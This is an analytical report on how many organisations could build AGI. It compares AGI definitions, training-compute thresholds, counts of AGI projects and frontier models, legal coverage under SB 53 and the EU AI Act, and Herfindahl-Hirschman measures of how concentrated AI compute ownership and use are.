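# How many actors could build AGI, and how concentrated the capacity is

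## What does it mean to be able to build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Earlier AI systems did one thing well, such as playing chess. Present systems do many things, some better than any person and some badly, and several of the world's richest companies are trying to close the remaining gaps. An actor is a person, organisation or state that can decide on its own to build or use an AI system. The number of actors capable of building AGI affects who could misuse the technology and who could regulate it. Estimates of this number differ widely, partly because people disagree about facts, such as who has which computer chips, but much of the disagreement arises because they use the same words to count different things.

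### Where the line falls

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, defined "minimal AGI" on the company's podcast in December 2025 as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can, according to StationLM's page on *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*. This is the lowest level on his scale. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as devising a scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that. The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, describes the test Legg proposes. A system must first pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then search for weak points, and it qualifies if they find none after months of looking. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by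 2028 at 50 percent and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, sets the bar higher. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 must derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human would pass, so this standard is near the top of the human range, well above Legg's minimal standard, which is near the middle. Hassabis also wants a system's abilities to be consistent across areas. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes an earlier interview in which he complained that models were very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others.

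The number of actors that had built AGI by September 2026 depends on the standard applied. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) recounts the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. By that standard, every organisation that has trained a general-purpose language model has built AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that month that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" about the company's model GPT-6 Astra. That would make the count one, plus any rival with a comparable model. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times such declarations were premature. By Legg's standard, then, the count was zero. It was also zero by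 Hassabis's standard, which was further from being met.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test of AGI, and that no test is generally accepted. It also shows that scores can depend heavily on how a test is set up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns against reading even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

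Researchers have tried to replace the single threshold for AGI with finer measures. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade systems separately on performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how many tasks they can do), so a chess program such as Stockfish ranks high on performance and low on generality. *A Definition of AGI* proposes a numerical measure based on human cognition. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, still found no clear framework for measuring progress and proposed their own. Anyone counting potential builders therefore has to choose a threshold, and a lower one puts AGI within reach of more developers sooner.

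### How developers make a frontier model

The systems in this dispute come from a handful of frontier developers, which are organisations that train models at or near the best capability of the day. These developers all follow roughly the same process.

Development begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a huge body of text, code and other data and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, which starts as billions of random numbers called parameters, predicts the next token in a passage. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats across all the data. Good predictions require grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, which is why Agüera y Arcas thinks that mastering language opens the way to everything else. As a rule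 of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per parameter for each token. A hypothetical network that uses all of its 500 billion parameters on each of 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether the program now runs. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. After training, developers improve results further by letting the model compute for longer before it answers and by connecting it to software ("scaffolding") that lets it use tools and work through long jobs as an agent.

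Developers run many smaller experiments to find out which data, network designs and training recipes deserve a full-sized run. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments and other research rather than to final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. The price of a final run, which newspapers tend to quote, therefore understates the cost of arriving at the recipe. Serving customers takes a lot of additional compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and about half for inference, the running of finished models.

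Building AGI takes five inputs: compute (the processing power for research, training and running models), data, algorithms, skilled staff and money. These partly substitute for each other. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, and money can buy most of the other inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on this in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). But substitution has limits. A government with $50 billion and no experienced researchers would have trouble spending it well, and a brilliant team without chips could not run the experiments needed to test its ideas.

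### Inventing, reproducing, running and wanting

"Having the capacity" can mean at least four things, so it may be true both that only a few companies could build AGI and that millions of people will have it.

To be the first to build AGI, an actor needs all five inputs at once. It must also pay for failed experiments, since nobody can know in advance which method will succeed.

Reproducing AGI should be easier than building it first. The follower knows that it is possible and often knows roughly how the leader did it. It can read published research, hire people who worked on the original and buy chips that have since become cheaper. It can also train its own model on the outputs of the stronger one (distillation). The number of actors able to reproduce a system therefore grows over time, even if the number able to invent the next one does not.

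Running a copy of a model takes no training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it with enough hardware. A thief who stole a closed model's parameters would also need only the hardware. Paying to use a model over the internet gives the user less control, because the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse or close the account. Scale also matters, because a person with one copy can do much less than a company that can run a million at once. OpenAI needed about half of its 2025 compute to serve roughly a billion users.

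Being able to do any of these things is different from wanting to, and plenty of actors with the means choose otherwise. Meta uses many of its AI chips to select posts and advertisements. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI values the deal at up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second site. SpaceX kept developing its own models and planned a large expansion of the second site, but the deal shows that an owner of frontier-scale hardware may prefer to rent it out. Conversely, many groups and governments might like to have AGI but lack nearly everything they would need to build it.

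### The assumption behind most counts

How many actors could build AGI depends on how it will be built, which is unknown. Most counts are based on the assumption that AGI will come from successors of today's frontier models, made in much the way described above. If so, the ability to train a frontier model today is a fair proxy for the ability to build AGI later.

Recent progress supports the assumption. In March 2025, Todd forecast that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation at the time of use and agent scaffolding would all keep delivering gains through 2028. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that all four were still doing so by October 2026, and that capabilities had already exceeded his figures for the end of that year. Professional forecasters and AI researchers had also underestimated the pace of progress.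 A method that keeps beating expectations is a reasonable bet for the next step, though extrapolation cannot rule out that some missing ability will stop it short.

People reject the assumption for different reasons, which change the count in different directions. Hassabis has named continual learning (learning all the time, whereas current models learn mainly in periodic training runs) and world models among the abilities he thought AGI still required, according to the same forum post on Hassabis. If AGI needs such breakthroughs, no one can build it yet. The proxy might still work, because the labs with the most researchers and the most compute for experiments are well placed to find what is missing. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, has a more radical objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and would be more compact than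 a person and learn better from less reading. On that view, AGI may need a new method and little compute, and ranking labs by their chips would be a poor guide to who could build it.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, question a different part of the assumption by suggesting that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. An organisation good at coordinating agents could then build AGI from models that others had trained, and a count of trainers would miss it. However, it would still depend on those trainers unless the models had open weights. The proxy is therefore serviceable for the next few years, but it becomes less reliable the more AGI turns out to differ from what the labs are making now.

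### Measuring concentration

A bare count treats a giant and a straggler alike. Economists deal with this by using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in 1945. With market shares s₁, s₂ and so on in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms have an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American authorities use to judge mergers, treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, traces this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman in 1969.

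For example, Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading labs were using in December 2025. It gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power as a lab's mix of AI chips. The estimates cover all the chips a lab uses, whether it owns or rents them (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

| Lab | H100-equivalents (Epoch AI median) | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
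|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100 | 2,219 |

The squares are calculated from unrounded shares. An HHI of 2,219 is equivalent to about 4.5 equal labs (10,000 ÷ 2,219). The medians are uncertain, but the result is fairly robust. Within Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, the most uneven split gives an HHI of about 2,800 (3.6 equal labs), and the most even gives about 2,060 (4.9). Exceeding the 1,800 threshold is less significant than it seems, because any group of five labs would score at least 2,000.

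The choice of denominator changes the index far more. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The five labs have 38 percent of that total and contribute only about 325 points to the index. If countless small users share the remaining chips, the index stays close to 325, equivalent to about 31 equal users. If a few larger users share them, but none is bigger than SpaceXAI, the index can rise to about 560, equivalent to 18 equal users. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, including some not yet installed. With that total as the denominator, the five labs' contribution drops to about 208 points.

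Changing what the shares measure has a similar effect. Akimitsu puts the HHI for frontier model usage at about 1,150, equivalent to almost nine equal providers, because customers spread their use across a dozen companies. Akimitsu advises drawing a market's boundary where substitution becomes hard. For AGI, that depends on how easily owners can switch chips from one use to another. A chip that ranks advertisements today could help train a model next year if its owner wanted to do so and had the staff. The five-lab figure therefore describes concentration among current contenders, while the worldwide figure comes closer to describing the hardware that a newcomer might rent, buy or commandeer.

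## How many organisations could build it today?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every project that aims to build AGI. It found 45 in 2017 and 72 in 2020. Both figures are far higher than the five labs in the compute table because the institute counted projects by their stated goals. Counts based on training runs, released models or legal duties give different totals, some as low as two.

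### Counting by stated aim

For the second survey, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched the web, academic journals, conference proceedings, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They also followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They included projects that described themselves as working towards AGI, or that were trying to build something the researchers judged to be AGI. Projects also had to show some public activity in the previous three years, though a blog post or an updated website was enough. The researchers listed separately projects that talked about AGI but showed little other activity.

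Almost all of the increase from 45 to 72 projects came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the new methods to 2017, they found 70 projects active that year. By 2020, 57 of those were still active and 15 new ones had started, so the number of projects had grown by two.

Even 72 is a lower bound. The researchers used only published information and searched mostly in English, so they would have missed secret projects and probably many in other languages. They also left out groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) unless they named AGI as their goal, because such groups would have far outnumbered the others. In hindsight this was a large omission, because every current frontier developer builds its models with deep learning.

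However, 72 is much too high as a count of organisations able to build AGI. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic efforts based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues used staff numbers as a rough proxy for capacity and warned that this might mislead. Capacity also depends on talent, money, compute and management, details of which projects often don't disclose. The technical approach matters too, and experts disagreed about which one would work.

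Lists of organisations trying to build AGI also go out of date quickly. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute grades the safety practices of nine companies it considers leading: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Only OpenAI and DeepMind appeared under their own names among the 72 projects of 2020. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not yet exist.

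### Counting by size of training run

Training compute is a better guide to whether an organisation has the means to build AGI, because a large run requires chips, money and a team that can keep thousands of machines working together. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models each year to 2030 will exceed a given amount of training compute. A notable model is one that advanced the state of the art, cost a lot to train, drew many citations or users, or was historically important.

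Three of the forecast's six inputs set the size of the largest training run: the money spent on its hardware, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, spending grows about threefold a year, computing power per dollar grows by 30 percent a year, and the length of the run grows by about 13 percent a year at first. Together, these increase the size of the largest run by a factor of about 4.4 a year, close to the trend of 4.6 that Epoch AI uses.

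The remaining three inputs determine how many models come close to that maximum: the number of notable models a year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the spread of run sizes since 2010. Over that period, a few models have typically used far more compute than many others. Epoch AI draws simulated models from the resulting distribution and counts those above the threshold. The median forecast is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

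Two further scenarios mark out what Epoch AI considers plausible extremes.

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models per year, 2030 | Of these, near the largest run | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

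In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and spending levels off. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and invest accordingly. Training alone would then need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, several times most forecasts for all AI data centres. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

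The forecast of 235 models is not a forecast of 235 contenders. The threshold stays fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP while the largest runs keep growing, so a run of that size would be ordinary by 2030. In the median scenario, only 11 of that year's models come within a factor of ten of the largest. The forecast also counts training runs, and one company can carry out several. Epoch AI does not count later refinements separately, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, count as one. It left a forecast of the number of developers to future work.

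An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the middle of Epoch AI's range, one chip completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000 chips. At $24,000 to $48,000 each, including servers and networking, they would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs in the compute table, had about 21 times that many H100-equivalents in December 2025. The hardware for one such run is no longer much of an obstacle for a large technology company, but nearly all universities and most start-ups still cannot afford it.

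So far, the known count is well below the forecast, which even in its conservative scenario has about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three models above that threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

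Part of the gap may be real, since labs use so much of their compute for experiments rather than final runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that the big companies have invested heavily in more efficient training methods. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Developers have little reason to pay for a bigger run if a smaller one can get the same result.

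Secrecy probably explains the rest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can sometimes work backwards from benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found that its estimates by this method were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it does not use the method for reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer. The newest and largest models are therefore the hardest to estimate, so the count of three is a minimum and almost certainly misses some of the strongest systems of 2026.

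Estimates for particular models also vary. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10²⁶. CSIS's list of three models above the threshold includes GPT-4.5 but not Opus 4. Anyone who uses the threshold to decide which companies can build frontier models is relying on estimates that could be off by more than their distance from it.

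The lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP gives a broader picture. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models that it judged to be above it, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Sorted by developer, the 33 came from 12 organisations:

- OpenAI, with eight models
- Google, with six
- Anthropic, with five
- xAI, Meta, Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection, with two each
- ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco, with one each

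Twelve is a reasonable count of the organisations that had done a training run on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. These are not the same set as the organisations with good models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of China's strongest developers, are absent from the list of 33. The list does include Aramco, as well as Inflection, although Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in 2024. A large run shows that an organisation once had the chips and the money, but not that it used them well or could do so again.

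### Counting by output

Released models are easier to observe than training runs. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025 and calculates a developer-level HHI of about 490. About 20 developers of equal size would produce the same HHI, so the industry looks highly competitive.

The count of 164 models uses a broad definition of the frontier. Akimitsu's data come from Epoch AI, but Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts only 95 for the same year. There cannot have been more cutting-edge models than notable ones, so the 164 must include many that were well behind the best.

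Model development is more concentrated at higher levels of training compute. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 of the 95 notable models, Google with 12, Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with 7 and xAI with 5, and the rest are spread thinly across companies and universities. Those counts give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 900, compared with about 1,370 for the 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

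| Models counted | Number | Developer-level HHI | Equivalent number of equal developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier" models released in 2025 | 164 | about 490 | 20 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 95 | about 900 | 11 |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, to mid-2025 | 33 | about 1,370 | 7 |

The last two indices, calculated from the published counts, are approximate because Stanford HAI can credit a joint model to more than one organisation and the 33 models span more than two years. But concentration clearly rises among models trained with more compute. The three models CSIS lists above 10²⁶ FLOP came from two companies, which gives an HHI of about 5,600.

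All these figures count every model equally, which is the main reason output looks so much less concentrated than compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and another trains one with 10²⁴. Each has half the models, so the HHI by output is 5,000. But the first company has 99 percent of the training compute, so the HHI by compute is about 9,800. Real training compute is also concentrated in the largest models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest model of a year uses about a fifth of the compute used by all that year's notable models.

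Publishing habits also distort the count. A company that releases a model in several sizes scores higher than one that releases a single strong model, and a model kept for internal use isn't counted. Alibaba had more notable models than Anthropic in 2025, but few people would infer that it was closer to AGI. A developer-level HHI of 490 is good evidence that many organisations can train a respectable model, but poor evidence of how many could train the best one.

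### Counting by law

Legal definitions of which developers are powerful enough to regulate offer another way to count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Legislators raised that threshold from $100 million in an earlier version to address opposition to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

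Sources disagree on how many companies the law covers. CSIS, working from Epoch AI's three models, concludes that in practice it covers only xAI and OpenAI. Brookings, another Washington think tank, puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also states that no existing model exceeds the threshold, which would mean the law doesn't yet cover anyone. That claim is wrong if Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 is even roughly correct.

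The companies' own conduct supports the higher count. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which is not one of CSIS's two companies, will comply. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is better evidence than public estimates because companies know how much compute they have used and outsiders do not, although some may have acted out of caution or to protect their reputation. Five is probably the safest figure for SB 53, with Microsoft as a possible sixth.

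The European Union's rules cover more developers. Under its AI Act, as CSIS describes it, basic duties begin at 10²³ FLOP, and a model that reaches 10²⁵ counts as posing "systemic risk", so its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model. A provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks if its model meets the systemic-risk condition, and may argue that the model should be exempt. The 12 developers above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 give a rough idea of how many companies the systemic-risk rules could cover. The true number differs because some of them may not offer their models in Europe and other developers have since passed the threshold.

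Signatures on the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the act, are a much weaker guide. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and the business-software company ServiceNow. It doesn't include Meta or any Chinese company. Companies sign to make it easier to comply with European law, and only a minority of the signatories train models large enough for the safety chapter to matter to them.

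According to CSIS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release. This list also has five companies, but includes Microsoft instead of Meta.

### A list in tiers

Together, the counts separate the organisations into fairly distinct groups, though no single count is conclusive. The table places each company in the highest tier whose test it meets, based on evidence from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

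| Tier | Test | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Current leaders | At least five models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and more than a million H100-equivalents in use in December 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| Compute-rich challengers | Train their own large models and have the hardware for very large runs, but do not meet the first test | Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, ByteDance |
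| Capable followers | Companies with at least two notable models in 2025, or a place in the 2026 safety index, but less known hardware | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax (China); LG AI Research (South Korea); Mistral (France) |
| Well-funded start-ups | Founded by former staff of leading labs, with at least $2 billion raised by the end of 2025, but no known run above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI |

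The three leaders stand apart mainly because they have repeatedly trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Each had at least five by mid-2025, and no other developer had more than two. Compute separates them less reliably, since Meta falls short of a million H100-equivalents by far less than the margin of error. Events in 2026 also set apart models from two of the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that the American government temporarily suspended its publicly released successor, Fable 5, on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

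The challengers could afford to join the leaders. When Epoch AI searched for very large models in mid-2025, it examined every recent release from the developers it knew had enough hardware. Those developers included every challenger except Amazon. Amazon belongs in this tier because it trains its own models and designs AI chips that make up a sizeable part of the world's compute. It is harder to measure what these companies lack. They may need people or a good training recipe, or they may simply not have decided to put AGI ahead of other uses for their chips. Nvidia, for instance, earns its money by selling chips to the others.

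The third tier's membership is the most debatable. The test excludes Huawei, which had one model just above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Baidu, which had one notable model in 2025. It also excludes universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four notable models that year, as many as DeepSeek, but academic groups often work with companies that supply the compute. Followers matter to the count because several build strong models with much less hardware than the leaders. If AGI needs less compute than the leaders are buying, this tier would benefit first.

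The start-ups have experienced people and money but little record of large-scale training. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. A start-up with $2 billion could buy the chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they would take a third to two-thirds of its money, and it would also have to pay for staff, electricity and the many experiments that come first. Renting chips is cheaper, and investors can add more money. Anthropic began in the same way, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, and within five years it was one of the three leaders. Inflection, co-founded in 2022 by a co-founder of DeepMind, also reached 10²⁵ FLOP but lost most of its staff to Microsoft soon afterwards.

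## Who holds the computing power?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three current leaders, rent nearly all their chips, mostly from companies that also train their own AI models. Capacity therefore takes two forms: owning chips, which lets a company decide what they will do once existing contracts run out, and having the staff and methods to turn chips into a frontier model. Only a few companies, Google among them, have both on a large scale.

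### Five owners

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The industry calls these five American companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of those come from TPUs, which Google designs itself, so it relies much less on Nvidia than the other four. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which leaves roughly 35 percent of the world total for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

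These shares set a minimum for the HHI for ownership. Google's quarter contributes 625 points. The other four owners' combined 46 percent adds about 530 if split evenly and more if not, so the total is at least roughly 1,150. Ownership is therefore at least as concentrated as it would be among nine equal owners. The five leading labs contribute only about 208 points when measured by the chips they use, as shares of the same total of chips sold.

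Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even if a property developer or outside investors own part of the data centre or a lender holds the chips as collateral. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only specialist AI developer that owned most of the compute it used.

No hyperscaler publishes a full count of its chips, so the estimates start with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reports to investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, which in recent years has been about half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024, adjusted for 2025 using Nvidia's later disclosures and each company's capital spending. It attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent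 to Meta, and about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. It then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The rise in the five companies' share of world compute is more certain than the share itself. An earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI later revised the share by several points, but the rise remained similar in size.

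The H100-equivalent is also a limited unit because it measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, which is only loosely related to how much useful work the chip does. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6, while its raw compute had grown by a factor of 2.6. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run considerably different numbers of agents.

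### Five users

Estimates of who uses the computing power are less certain than estimates of who owns it, because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals and the main evidence.

| Lab | Median | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | The company's own figures for electrical power |
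| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's total, minus cloud customers and other internal uses |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's total, minus advertising and content systems |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its Colossus data centres |

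OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that this amounted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 900 per megawatt, based on the power that each Nvidia model draws and the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got 1.64 million.

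The evidence for Anthropic's capacity is weaker. In its memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to distort this figure, and it is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. The mismatch may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Google's and Amazon's chips. However, the physical evidence supports a large total, since Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

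Google and Meta use their computing power for more than frontier AI, so it is hard to decide how much to attribute to their AI labs. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. But some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for paying customers, and some of the other half ranks search results and videos. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. Outside analysts estimated that Meta's compute was split evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, before the company shifted its priorities towards frontier AI.

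Epoch AI concludes that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The estimated share depends on how long chips take to install. The earlier figure of 38 percent assumes that chips are running one quarter after they are sold. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the share rises to around half. However, a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs.

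The rest of the world's compute is used for recommendation systems, open-weight models, work by weaker language-model developers, and AI for images, biology and robotics. A newcomer could in principle draw on this large reserve, but the hyperscalers own much of it too.

### How far concentration could go

Epoch AI's illustration of future concentration starts with two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, that together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute. Suppose they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

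share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

After two and a half years it reaches 41 percent, and after five years 84 percent, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80. The formula would pass 100 percent after 5.6 years, so growth must slow before then.

The starting point is reasonable, since Epoch AI's later medians give the two labs about 18 percent. The growth rates are harder to establish. OpenAI did quadruple its compute in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every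 9 months* gives a lower rate, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, for the capacity of the chips sold each quarter. If that rate persists, growth in the total will gradually slow towards it.

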